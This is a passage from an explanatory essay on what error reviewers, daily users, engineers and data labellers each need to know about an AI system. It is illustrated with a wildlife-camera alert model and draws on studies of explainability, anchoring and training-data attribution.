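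The reviewer could check more pictures, but she would need about 1,300, or 11 hours of work, for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. It may be easier to keep a running total across batches. If she checked 500 pictures from each of four similar batches, the chance of finding no misses in any of them would be about 1%. Her screen should therefore show the results of earlier samples as well as the current one.

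She also needs to know which total a percentage is based on. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) is about random checks of items that a filter has excluded from review. It distinguishes two figures that people could easily confuse: missed items as a share of all items, and missed items as a share of those the filter should have found. Pictures with missed animals make up 0.2% of all the charity's pictures, but 10% of the pictures that contain the animal. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the system almost perfect.

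A reviewer can improve her chances of finding a miss by sampling more heavily from pictures that scored just below the limit for an alert. Suppose there are 1,000 such pictures, containing 15 of the 20 misses. If she took 250 pictures from this group and 250 from the rest, the chance of finding no misses would fall from 33% to about 1%. To estimate the total number of misses, she would then have to count each miss from the first group four times and each miss from the rest about 33 times.

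This helps only if the misses are near the limit. The slow upload in Fergus's bench test produced no detection at all, and a reviewer who looked only at near misses would never find a failure like that. She should always take part of her sample from pictures in which the model detected nothing.

A small first check can show where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited 350 AI-labelled LinkedIn records and found 62 misses but only 8 false positives. It estimated that misses accounted for 91% of the bias in its results, so it directed further checks to the records the model had not flagged. With a different labelling rule, the share was 51%, so it recommended checking both groups. The charity has far more false alarms than misses. But if missing an animal is as bad as 50 wasted drives, its 20 misses account for about two-thirds of the total harm, and it would make sense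 to spend a good part of the reviewer's time on them.

All these calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every animal she sees. If she overlooks one in five, the chance that she finds none in a sample of 500 rises from 33% to 42%. The coordinator can measure how often she overlooks an animal by adapting Duolingo's method and adding a few unflagged pictures known to contain one.

### When more information makes review worse

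All this gives the reviewer more to look at, and she may already have too much. Whatever the system shows her may also *anchor* her judgement, meaning she starts from its answer and doesn't move far enough from it.

The evidence for anchoring is fairly strong. Earlier proctors had found nothing wrong with the sessions in the first Duolingo experiment, but when an alert was attached, other proctors upheld it half the time. A second look might have raised a few suspicions even without an alert, and the experiment had no group to test this. But a second look alone seems unlikely to explain such a high figure, especially as the researchers had excluded sessions that proctors had referred for further review.

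Ortmann Lee also describes a study from the Wharton business school in which people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning questions. They scored about 25 percentage points higher than they did unaided when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 80% of the time. These people were not trained reviewers, who may do better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of supporting human judges who can see the output of a mostly correct AI, and describes giving them meaningful help as "non-trivial".

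Gaube and colleagues cite studies to argue that neither explanations nor transparency guarantees that an overseer understands a system or can intervene reliably. They add that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting outputs quickly. A reviewer under such a target has little reason to read even a good explanation.

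The evidence on workload is more mixed. The tutors found whole conversations tiring to read, but generally thought the demands manageable. One objected that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". This suggests that knowing what happened to their feedback might have made the load easier to bear. However, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* warns that telling reviewers how many cases they haven't checked may overwhelm them, or tempt them to check everything again.

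These objections apply more to some kinds of information than to others. The system's verdict on a picture is the most likely to anchor the reviewer, so she should see it after she has recorded her own. The pictures taken before and after it are evidence she can judge for herself. She doesn't need figures such as the error rate for each species while reviewing a single picture, and a monthly summary would do.

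The charity could reduce anchoring and look for misses at the same time by shuffling the 670 alerts together with 500 unflagged pictures and hiding which were which. The reviewer would then have to decide about each picture without knowing what the model had found. About 181 of the 1,170 pictures, or 15%, would contain the animal. This would probably hold her attention better than a pile of unflagged pictures, where only about one in 470 contains it. But the review would take nearly ten hours, so it suits a monthly check. If a ranger is waiting for an answer, the reviewer needs to know which pictures raised an alert so she can look at those first.

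## What do daily users need to know?

While the reviewer works, the ranger must decide what to do about an alert on her phone. She can accept it and drive out, check it first, change it (by correcting the species, for example) or ignore it. Doctors, bank clerks and developers who supervise software agents face similar choices, often many times a day. Each choice takes time from the rest of their work, so they may never read anything that takes more than a minute to absorb.

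Probably the most useful thing for the ranger to know is when the system tends to fail. Suppose it does much worse in the dark:

| | Alerts | Right | Share right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By day | 270 | 150 | 56% |
| By night | 400 | 30 | 8% |
| Total | 670 | 180 | 27% |

If she has time for 300 drives and picks alerts at random, she can expect to find about 81 animals. If she answers every daytime alert and spends the remaining 30 drives on night alerts, she can expect about 152. With only the overall figure of 27%, she would not have known which alerts to choose.

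Even this fact matters only if it changes what she does. If missing an animal is as bad as 50 wasted drives, an alert is worth a drive when it has more than a 1 in 51 chance of being right. The night alerts are well above that threshold, so she should answer them all if she has time. If a miss is only as bad as two wasted drives, the threshold is 1 in 3 and she should ignore the night alerts. She therefore needs to know how bad the coordinator considers a miss, which has nothing to do with how the model works.

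She also needs to know what to do next, such as whom to call and which track to take. If she thinks an alert is wrong, she needs to know how to override it, and whether dismissing it cancels the patrol or only clears her own screen. She also needs to know who is held responsible for the result. A ranger who would be blamed for a missed animal, but not for wasted fuel, will sensibly drive out for almost every alert.

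### Asking designers and asking users

The question bank in *Questioning the AI* offers a ready-made list of what users might ask. Its makers surveyed the explanation methods that existed in 2020 and worked out which questions each method could answer. They then added questions about a model's data, output and performance. This produced nine categories, shown here with invented examples for the ranger:

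| Category | What the ranger might ask |
|---|---|
| Input | What pictures did the model learn from? |
| Output | What kinds of alert can it send? |
| Performance | How often are its alerts right? |
| How | How does it generally tell one species from another? |
| Why | Why did this picture raise an alert? |
| Why not | Why didn't it report a goat? |
| What if | What would it report if the animal were further away? |
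| How to be that | What would have to change for it to report a goat instead? |
| How to still be this | How much could the picture change and still raise the same alert? |

The researchers extended this list with questions from their interviews with design practitioners, so it reflects users' needs second-hand. The list also started from the questions that algorithms could answer. None of its nine categories is about overriding an output or who is responsible for it, presumably because no explanation algorithm could answer such questions.

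In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) put the questions to 20 active users of Merlin in interviews of about an hour each. Merlin is a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose people with different backgrounds. Seven had years of birding experience or worked with birds, and another seven knew little about birds. Five used, studied or worked with AI in their daily lives.

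In a survey based on the question bank, with an extra category on transparency, participants said which questions they could already answer and which they were curious about. For every question, most or all participants said they could answer it, were curious about it, or both. Taken at face value, this would mean that users need to know the answers to all the questions.

The researchers then asked how much effort people would make to find out. Ten of the 20 were unwilling to make much effort. One, who preferred not to know how the app reached its answers, said "I don't want to ruin the mystique." Those willing to contact the developers or experiment with the data worked with AI themselves. But all 20 wanted practical information that would help them get better results from the app.

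A designer who stopped after the survey could have filled the app with answers that hardly anyone would read. Ticking "curious" on a list takes little effort, so a question bank is better for making sure an interview covers the relevant topics than for measuring what people need.

### Knowing when the system tends to fail

Several Merlin users wanted to know in general what the app could and couldn't do, and some had tried to find out by playing it the sounds of other animals, imitating birds, shortening recordings or removing the location to see whether the answer changed. This is close to what an auditor does, although they were only trying to use the app better.

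Eight participants wanted to see how confident the app was. A confidence score would help if answers scored at 80% were right about eight times in ten, but a user can't check this from a single answer. Another participant suggested that the app could give a less specific answer when it was unsure, such as "some kind of wren". That seems a good idea, since such an answer is easier to act on than a species name and a number.

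Professionals also want to know an AI system's limits before they start using it. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI assistant's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the assistant's strengths and limitations, its point of view (for instance, whether it tended to grade cancers as more or less severe) and what its makers had designed it to do best. They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion, when it helps to know how that colleague's standards differ from one's own.

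The participants in this laboratory study were new to the assistant, so it shows what experts ask for at the beginning. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to provide that information. The first finding was that common performance figures didn't help. A pathologist who disagrees with the assistant needs to know which of them is more likely to be wrong about that kind of case, and the pathologists didn't know their own error rates.

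The engineers had compared the model with general pathologists and found it particularly good at telling the two lowest grades of cancer apart. The team therefore made it a rule that pathologists who were unsure between grade group 1 and grade group 2 should consider the model's suggestion carefully if it graded the cancer as group 1, because pathologists tended to grade too high in such cases.

The rule went into a set of training slides for a larger trial. Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*, report that 20 pathologists reviewed 240 biopsies in this trial, and that using the assistant was associated with better grading. Seventeen of them completed a survey about the slides afterwards. Although the team had sent out a summary every week, only nine mentioned the rule:

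| | Accuracy without the assistant | Accuracy with the assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nine who mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% |
| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% |

The two groups did about equally well without the assistant, so the nine were probably not just better pathologists. But they may have paid more attention to the assistant in general. Cai and colleagues made the comparison only after the trial and say it can't establish a cause. A stronger test would give the rule to a random half of the pathologists.

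Still, the result suggests that a short rule is worth trying, and that people should see it when they need it. A night alert to the ranger could include advice to look at the next picture before driving. The charity would first need to find out how often rangers mistake a goat for the rare animal in the dark, because the rule should depend on whether the rangers or the AI system are better at telling them apart.

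The pathologists were also much more worried about missed tumours than about false alarms. They could examine a suspicious patch that the assistant had marked, but nothing would draw their attention to one it had overlooked. The team adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours. A ranger is worse off, since a pathologist at least has the whole slide in front of her.

How much detail people need depends on their experience. A radiologist in *From Tool to Agent* wanted bleeding-detection software to warn him when a scan differed from those it had learned from, or when something such as the thickness of the image slices might limit its performance. He also complained that experts and trainees saw the same screen. Experts in the study wanted brief signals to compare with their own judgement, while less experienced doctors needed longer explanations to learn from. Similarly, a new ranger might want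 to see how the rare animal's markings differ from a goat's, but an experienced one would find this a nuisance.

### Knowing what to do next

Portal Telemedicina's patients in remote parts of Brazil have their hearts recorded at a local clinic, and a specialist elsewhere reads the recordings. About 7.5% of the company's medical examinations are of poor quality. The specialist often discovers the problem after the patient has gone home, so the patient has to return. The company therefore developed a model to flag poor recordings while the patient was still at the clinic.

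*Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* describes what the company's executives, developers and technicians thought of three ways to explain these flags. A *saliency map* coloured the recording from purple to red to highlight the parts that most influenced the model's output. A *counterfactual* showed the same recording with its faulty part replaced by a normal one. A *model card* described the model's purpose, data and limits on a single page.

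All nine participants found the saliency maps useful, and nearly all, including the technicians, thought the maps were the best choice for technicians at work. Participants thought counterfactuals could help train technicians or show doctors how an AI system makes decisions. Most considered model cards suitable for executives choosing a model and for doctors using one, but nobody thought a technician would need a model card during an examination.

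This evidence is partly second-hand. No doctors took part, so the views about doctors came from other people. The interviewers asked participants to imagine being a nurse or technician, but only the technicians could answer from experience. Some reasons for preferring maps also had little to do with technicians' needs. One participant called maps "the simplest way to begin, technically."

What a technician needs to know depends on the consequences of a mistake. On a realistic mix of recordings, 68% of those the model flagged were poor, and it caught 42% of all the poor recordings. If 75 of every 1,000 recordings are poor, it would flag about 32 of those and about 15 good ones. Repeating a good recording presumably takes a few minutes, which is much less trouble than a second journey, so a technician could reasonably accept every flag without an explanation.

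She would still have to make the second recording better than the first. The cause could be a misplaced electrode, a worn wire or a patient who moved, and each needs a different fix. A map of where the recording looks bad may narrow down the causes, but it doesn't identify which one to fix. An explanation of a flag also can't help with the other 43 poor recordings, which aren't flagged. For those, she mainly needs to know that a missing flag doesn't mean the recording is good.

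The researchers planned a twelve-week trial in six clinics to find out whether the maps helped. They would compare technicians who saw only the flag, those who also saw the map, and those who saw neither. Each clinic would try two of these arrangements and switch halfway. Technicians would press one button to agree with the model or override it, and another to say whether they had repeated the recording. The separate buttons were a good idea because in an emergency a technician might agree that a recording was poor but have no time to make another.

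AIhub's *Applying explainable AI algorithms to healthcare* reported in October 2022 that the lead researcher, Ana Lucic, was still waiting for the results. None seem to have appeared since, so it is unclear whether the maps improved anyone's work.

Merlin users were much less enthusiastic about the same kind of explanation. Kim and colleagues showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation, including heatmaps (another name for saliency maps). Some participants liked the heatmaps, but many complained that they were too coarse and just highlighted the whole bird. Most participants preferred explanations that put boxes around parts of the bird and matched each to a similar part in a photograph the model had seen. This resembled how birdwatchers teach one another, and 14 participants hoped to learn from the explanations to identify birds on their own.

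The difference between the two studies makes sense because a heatmap shows location, which only the technician needs. The technician already knows that the whole recording matters and wants to find the bad part, whereas the birdwatcher can see where the bird is and wants to know which markings distinguish it.

Some birdwatchers also wanted advice on what to do differently. One questioned the value of a heatmap: "Does it make you take a different photo?" Another had already learned to choose clear side views and brighten dark pictures before giving them to the app. On the reserve, a message that tall grass was blocking half of a camera's view would similarly give the ranger something to fix.

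The participants judged these explanations without using them to identify birds outdoors. The mock-ups also didn't show how the app had actually reached its answers, because the researchers had no access to Merlin's models. Two participants worried that a convincing explanation could make people more confident in a wrong identification. Nobody tested whether the popular explanations had this effect, but their resemblance to human teaching might make it more likely.

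### Overriding the system and answering for the result

*Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a study of trust among users of Merlin, acknowledges that the app is generally low-stakes. A birdwatcher who doubts its answer can ignore it and will seldom have to explain why. People who use AI at work often do have to explain themselves, and sometimes have to explain decisions they didn't make.

*From Tool to Agent* is about this problem. Its 16 participants, all in the United States, were six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work the study classed as management: two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply-chain analyst. For each system, the researchers asked who made the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences if it went wrong. This led them to classify the systems as assistants, arbiters and managers.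 The same camera model could take any of these positions on the reserve:

| Position of the system | What it does on the reserve | What the ranger needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Sends an alert, and she decides whether to drive out | When alerts are unreliable, and what else the animal might be |
| Arbiter | Closes a footpath when the animal appears, and she explains this to villagers | Why the path is closed, what would reopen it and who can make an exception |
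| Manager | Draws up the patrol rota, and she must justify any departure from it | How it shares out night shifts over time, and where to object |

The doctors used AI assistants but made the final decision themselves and were accountable for it, so they wanted information to compare with their own judgement, including the alternatives the system had evaluated.

The bank employees worked with arbiters, software that approved or refused loans, and had to tell customers the decision. One said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." The researchers call this mismatch between who decides and who answers an *accountability-authority asymmetry*. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and all he could do was apologise. The employees wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the customer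 could change. An explanation designed for the employee alone would not be enough, since she has to be able to repeat it to someone who knows nothing about the software and may be upset.

Workers who answered to managers could often depart from the system's output, but they felt pressure to justify doing so. The recruiting director said that once the software had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." An override button would not remove this pressure. Workers also need to know what counts as a good reason to disagree, and whether colleagues who disagreed got into trouble.

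One of the crew members wondered why the scheduling software always put the same colleague at the bar, and whether speed was the reason. To find out, he would need a record of assignments over several weeks and the rules behind them, because an explanation of today's assignment could not tell him. He also missed talking to managers and other workers, which he did much less after the software arrived. Workers often learn the reasons for decisions in such conversations, so an employer who replaces those conversations with a screen may create a need for information that didn't exist before.

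The three positions help us work out what someone needs, but the study can't show that they cause the differences. All the assistants were in healthcare, all the arbiters were in banks and all the managers were in the third group, as the researchers acknowledge. Doctors might want to check a system's reasoning whatever its position. A better test would include a hospital system that refused treatments and left the doctor to tell the patient. The researchers also interviewed no bank customers, so they can only report what employees thought would satisfy customers.

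A better explanation would not solve all of the bank employees' problems. Two of them described customers bankrupted by a natural disaster or an event involving their medical insurance. They thought the software had missed these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to add this information or change the decision. Even if it had explained every refusal perfectly, they would have understood the mistake but still had to tell the customer about the refusal. The employee needs to know who can reopen the application, and the bank has to give somebody that authority.

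## What do engineers need to know?

Engineers can change the model, unlike a bank employee who thinks a refusal is a mistake or a ranger who keeps driving out to false alarms set off by goats. But engineers seldom see a failure happen. They start from someone else's account of it, which may be no more than "another false alarm last night".

To repair a failure, an engineer usually reproduces it, finds similar cases, locates the cause, makes a change and checks that the change hasn't caused new problems. At each step she needs information from people in other roles.

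### From a complaint to a repair

Suppose the ranger complains that a goat set off an alert at two in the morning. To reproduce the alert, the engineer needs the original picture, the version of the model that was running and its settings that night. If she tries the picture on a newer version and gets no alert, she still won't know why the old version sent one.

She may also need to know what else was happening at the time. In Fergus's bench test, the software read a picture before the upload had finished. If this happened on the reserve, the complete picture would be on the disk by the time she looked. The model would probably find the animal in it, and she might conclude that nothing was wrong.

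Large AI companies have similar trouble. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently worsened the answers of its model Claude in August and early September 2025. At first, the company found it hard to tell complaints about the bugs from normal variation in user feedback, but by late August the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. According to Anthropic, as quoted in Willison (2025), its tests didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

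In 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another series of complaints to three separate changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so the symptoms depended on when people used the product and which features they used. A personal web page, cozypet, quotes Anthropic as saying that it couldn't at first reproduce the problems through its own use of the product or its tests. An engineer who treated the complaints as one problem would have looked for a single cause that didn't exist. To separate them, she needed to know the date of each complaint and the feature involved.

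The charity's engineer can get similar help from the error reviewer. Of the 490 false alarms, 370 came at night. If the reviewer also noted what each picture really showed, the engineer might discover that 260 of those 370 were goats. She would then know that the ranger had described a common problem, and she would have 260 pictures to study. If the reviewer only pressed "wrong", somebody would have to go through the pictures again. Error-analysis tools can group similar failures, but a person still has to identify what the pictures show.

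The cause may lie in the data, the model or the way people use the system:

| Where the cause lies | What might have happened | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labellers followed a rule to mark any doubtful animal as the rare one | The labeller and whoever wrote the rule |
| Model | The software shrinks each picture until the animal's markings disappear | The engineer |
| Use | A herder has started keeping goats beside a camera at night | The ranger |

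A bad labelling rule is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Whoever wrote it may have wanted to avoid missing a rare animal, and if every label follows the rule, an engineer who checks the labels against it will find no mistakes.

Suppose she replaces the rule, has the doubtful pictures labelled again and retrains the model. She then compares the old and new versions on the 10,000 pictures from the reserve, which neither learned from. Someone has to label all 10,000 pictures first, not just the alerts.

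| | Old model | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Animals found | 180 | 176 |
| Misses | 20 | 24 |
| False alarms | 490 | 340 |

The new model prevents 150 wasted drives but misses four more animals. It is an improvement only if a miss is less bad than 37.5 wasted drives (150 / 4). The engineer therefore needs to know how many wasted drives the coordinator considers as bad as one miss. If the figure is 50, the charity should keep the old model.

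The extra misses may also be due to chance. Suppose the new model finds four animals that the old one missed, but misses eight that the old one found. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 39% of the time. To find out, the engineer needs more labelled pictures of the animal, which may take months to collect for a rare species.

### Who uses explanations of a model

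Researchers have put much of their effort into explanation methods, which could help an engineer find the cause of a problem. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations to find out who used these methods in practice.

About 20 of them were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations. Most struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and wanted to know which kinds of input it handled worst. Several worried that data would change after deployment without anyone noticing.

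The other 30 or so people described how their organisations used explanations. The most common users were machine-learning engineers and researchers, who mainly wanted to debug a model or check it before deployment. Experts such as loan officers and content moderators came next. Of the eight example deployments Bhatt and colleagues list, five were for engineers, three for other staff, and none for the people affected by the decisions.

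Organisations didn't show explanations to outsiders because some took too long to compute, some risked revealing private data, and many didn't match what experts in the subject believed. Around half of the people in this second group were research scientists or engineers, so the interviews may overstate engineers' share of the use.

The most popular methods divide responsibility for an output among the model's inputs, often using *Shapley values*. Suppose a model puts the average loan applicant's risk of default at 20%. For one applicant, it would predict 30% given only her income, 50% given only her debts, and 90% given both. Her debts add 30 percentage points if the model receives them first (50 − 20) and 60 if it receives them second (90 − 30), so their Shapley value is the average, 45. The same calculation gives a value of 25 for her income. Together they account for the full 70-point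 difference between her and the average applicant. Each additional input doubles the number of combinations, so in practice engineers use approximations.

The engineer now knows that the applicant's debts influenced the model's output most, but she doesn't know whether they should have, or whether the record included somebody else's debts by mistake. A loan officer might know. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally judged explanations by whether they agreed with experts, so even a method designed for engineers depends on somebody outside engineering.

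Explanations can reveal faults that don't show up in test scores. One company built models to detect facial expressions in videos of drivers. Its model for raised cheeks concentrated on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. Heatmaps helped the company's engineers examine such problems one video at a time. But the company had 100 million frames and found that combining the heatmaps told it almost nothing, so the engineers couldn't use them to find similar failures.

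### What Siemens found at each stage

Engineers do more than test finished models. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), Decker, Gross and colleagues, all from Siemens, interviewed 36 people from their own company, startups, research institutes and technical associations about how people used explanations throughout a model's development and use.

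The participants were 11 data scientists, eight managers, three machine-learning researchers, three team leaders, three salespeople, three safety engineers, two service technicians, two certification engineers and one domain expert (someone who knows the subject of the data). The paper's text gives the number of data scientists as 19, which is probably a mix-up with the 19 participants in industrial automation.

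| Stage | What the interviews showed | What research offered |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | People hoped explanations would help them find biased data and wrong labels | Many methods, which were not popular with practitioners |
| Building the model | Data scientists wanted help choosing a type of model and its settings | Some early methods |
| Testing | Some data scientists relied heavily on explanations to trace errors, while others used only test scores | Most of the available methods |
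| Deployment | Users needed explanations in familiar terms, and many methods were too slow | Plenty of work on algorithms, much less on people |
| Monitoring | Whoever watches the system needs to know the cause and urgency of a problem, and what to do | Only a few methods |

Decker and colleagues conclude that practitioners don't use many of the methods researchers have developed, and want others that don't exist yet. This gap between research and practice is most obvious in data work, where relevant methods exist but few people seem to know them, and in monitoring, where people want help but researchers have produced little.

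In testing, explanations helped data scientists judge whether a model had learned sensible relationships, but often not whether it was ready for use. Many of them also had no realistic test environment. Data scientists tended to dislike taking responsibility for their models, partly because they found the risks hard to understand.

Data scientists depended on domain experts to choose suitable data, define test cases and confirm that the model was right. Without this help, they could need months to learn enough about the subject. Ten minutes with the ranger might help the charity's engineer more than another explanation method.

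Participants disagreed about who should monitor a system after launch and what to monitor. Some would watch the model and others the data. In some cases, people thought it was enough to watch a business figure, such as a factory's throughput, and investigate the AI only if it got worse. This would work badly on the reserve, where the charity could miss animals for months without any obvious change in its results.

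The study's positive findings about explanations need some caution because the researchers based their questions on 11 hypotheses, nearly all of which assumed that explanations were useful, such as "XAI improves AI testing" (XAI means explainable AI). They also quote no one directly and rarely say how many people held a view. The gaps they report are still fairly convincing, since people answering questions based on those assumptions had little reason to invent them.

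Later evidence only partly supports Bhatt and colleagues. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. In studies before 2022, practitioners mostly improvised their explanation work. Since 2023 this work has become more routine, and practitioners increasingly adapt standard methods to show what matters to a particular audience. In healthcare and finance, designing explanations with domain experts is now more often an explicit part of someone's job. Explanations therefore seem less confined to engineers than they were in 2019, but the review doesn't count who uses them, so engineers may well still be the main users.

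### Tracing a mistake to the training data

*Training-data attribution* is an attempt to identify which training pictures led a model to confuse a goat with the rare animal. Heatmaps and Shapley values for the model's inputs don't show this. In the basic method, an engineer removes one example from the training data, retrains the model and measures how its error on a particular case changes.

A common measure of error is *loss*, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose the model gives the ranger's goat a 20% chance of being a goat, so its loss is −ln(0.2) = 1.61. After the engineer removes one mislabelled picture and retrains, the probability rises to 50% and the loss falls to 0.69. The attribution is the new loss minus the old one:

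0.69 − 1.61 = −0.92

The negative number means the mislabelled picture was making this mistake worse. A single picture rarely has such a large effect. If the training data held 50,000 pictures and each retraining took an hour, testing them all this way would take nearly six years.

Engineers therefore need approximations, such as *influence functions*. An insurance company in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted to use them to show customers which past drivers had most affected their premiums. The calculation was too slow and kept picking out the same few unusual drivers, who affected everyone's results, instead of drivers similar to the customer.

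Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, asked ten practitioners what they would want from attribution. Six were developers, and four used AI systems in healthcare or human resources. Two researchers coded the interviews separately and then discussed their differences.

The developers had good reason to be interested, because they spent much of their time preparing data, and several used standard models that they didn't expect to improve much. Their problems included missing and wrong labels, data that had changed since training, and dates that software had read as ordinary numbers. Two said that when something went wrong, they checked the data before the model.

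The engineers wanted attribution to help them improve the data, and expected it to point to mislabelled or unusual examples. One thought he would learn little from a single example in a large dataset, and preferred results for whole groups of data. Group results make sense for the charity, because it could see what to fix much more easily from a group such as the night pictures labelled in March than from one blurred picture of a goat.

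Another developer pointed out that training the same model twice on the same data can give different results. So an engineer who removes a picture and sees a small change can't be sure that the removal caused it.

None of the ten used attribution, and the developers didn't know the method until the researchers described it. Their interest is a reason to try attribution, but not evidence that it would work for them. The researchers also recruited participants through their own network. The developers' answers about work they already did are more informative. One said he couldn't tell by himself whether a model was doing the right thing: "business have to tell me". Attribution might have led him to the examples behind an output, but he would still have needed someone else to tell him whether the output was wrong.

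### What engineers know about their data in 2026

Engineers still find it difficult to trace a failure to the data that caused it. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine practitioners worked on AI for cars and other safety-critical systems. The rest worked in telecoms, industrial automation, data services and general-purpose models.

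Some car makers used to have separate programs for recognising objects, planning a route and controlling the vehicle, so engineers could inspect what passed between them. A single model that turns camera images directly into steering has no such intermediate outputs to inspect. One participant called this a "pixel to torque" problem. If the car turns wrongly, engineers may have to change the data or the model and compare the results to find out why.

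Part of the problem is that different teams looked after the data sources, the models and the checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct. Mismatched assumptions between teams can cause similar problems.

Engineers also have too much data to inspect by hand. One participant's team trained a first model on its labelled data, then ran it over the same data and looked for unusually high losses. A high loss often meant the label was wrong, so the team corrected those labels before training again.

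This takes much less work than removing pictures one by one, but Gopinath and colleagues point out that it is circular, because the model learned from labels of the same kind. On the reserve, the check would probably catch the mistake if a labeller accidentally marked one clear picture of a goat as the rare animal. But if she had marked thousands of doubtful goats that way because of the labelling rule, the model would have learned to do the same, so the losses on those pictures would be low and the check would not flag them.

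Other problems come from data that nobody has. A participant who worked with crash data said that the most severe crashes destroy the equipment that records them. His team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the ones responsible for most deaths. Engineers can sometimes generate artificial data to fill the gap, but another participant warned that examples generated from a few real ones tend to resemble them. Engineers could turn five night photographs of a rare animal into 5,000 without showing it in any new position. Artificial data can also be better than real data. One participant trusted computer-generated distances more than outdoor measurements, which were unreliable.

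The study includes little about suppliers. One participant, who worked on training data for language models, accepted only data with a suitable licence or contract, but said it was impossible at that scale to know what was legal. An engineer who buys labelled pictures may similarly receive the pictures and labels without the rules the labellers followed or any record of which pictures they found doubtful.

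In newer systems, engineers can also look for the cause of a fault in an AI agent's memory, because some agents keep notes from earlier work and use them again. One participant described a coding agent that behaved strangely until somebody cleared its memory and reloaded the code. An engineer who checked only the model and its training data would not have found the fault. Only three participants discussed agent memory in depth, so it is too early to say how common such faults are.

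The study shows that these problems occur in organisations with plenty of engineering skill. It can't show how widespread any of them are, because one researcher coded all the interviews and most participants did safety-critical work.

### Whether engineers are well served

Researchers have designed many explanation tools for engineers, who have more tools than rangers or labellers do. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners praise ready-made toolkits for saving them from building everything themselves. The smile-detection company's experience shows that such tools can reveal real faults.

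Engineers can misread explanations of a model's behaviour. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found similar mistakes. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), based on interviews with practitioners and academic researchers, also reports that judging the quality of an explanation is a key difficulty. An engineer who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one may be better off with no explanation.

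The tools also cover only part of the job. According to Deng and colleagues, they concentrate on a model's outputs and help much less with labelling or the early study of data. Better tools could fill some of these gaps, for instance by showing the engineer which version of the labelling rules applied to each picture. But she can't learn from analysing the model that a herder has moved his goats, or how bad the coordinator considers a miss.

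*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) found that making sense of a model often involves people in different roles, who do it partly to build trust in one another. This fits the five steps better than an engineer studying a heatmap alone does. She is well served once she has the right cases and knows what counts as a mistake, but she depends on other people for both.

Users often have no good way to tell engineers about problems. Deng and colleagues found that companies tend to learn about users' problems through customer support or general user research, which rarely looks for harms the system might cause. Labellers have even fewer ways to report problems. Many work for outside contractors and have little or no direct contact with the engineers, so a labeller who suspects that a rule is causing goats to be labelled as rare animals may have nobody to tell.

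## What do data labellers know, and what are they not told?

A labeller who suspects that a rule is causing goats to be labelled as rare animals has information the engineer needs. Whether the engineer hears about it depends largely on how the organiser has arranged the labelling.

In the usual routine, a labeller reads instructions, studies a few examples and then goes through a queue of pictures, messages or chatbot answers. Somebody compares some of her answers with approved ones, or with other labellers' answers, and gives her a quality score that may affect her pay or her chance of further work. When labellers disagree about an item, the majority answer is used or a senior person decides.

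After a few thousand pictures, a labeller has probably seen more odd cases than whoever wrote the instructions. She knows which animals are easy to confuse, which situations the instructions don't cover and which shortcuts get a good score. Very little of this reaches the finished dataset, which normally holds one label per picture. An engineer can't tell from it which pictures the labeller recognised at once and which she puzzled over for a minute.

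The labeller also lacks information, and on the reserve she might need it for quite ordinary decisions:

| What she may lack | What she would use it for |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the labels | Deciding whether a tail at the edge of a picture counts |
| The reason for a rejected answer | Telling a slip from a different reading of the rule |
| News of what the labels led to | Learning that the goats she marked caused false alarms |
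| Someone to ask | Reporting that the rules don't mention dead animals |

### Two readings of one rule

Suppose the charity's contractor has three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo, label the same 1,000 pictures. The instructions tell them to mark every picture that shows the rare animal. The whole animal is visible in 140 pictures, and another 60 show only a tail or a leg at the edge of the frame. Ada marks those 60 too, because a tail or a leg is part of the animal. Ben doesn't, because every example in the instructions shows a whole animal. Both are careful, and each would give the same answers again if they redid the work. Cleo happens to read the rule as Ada does.

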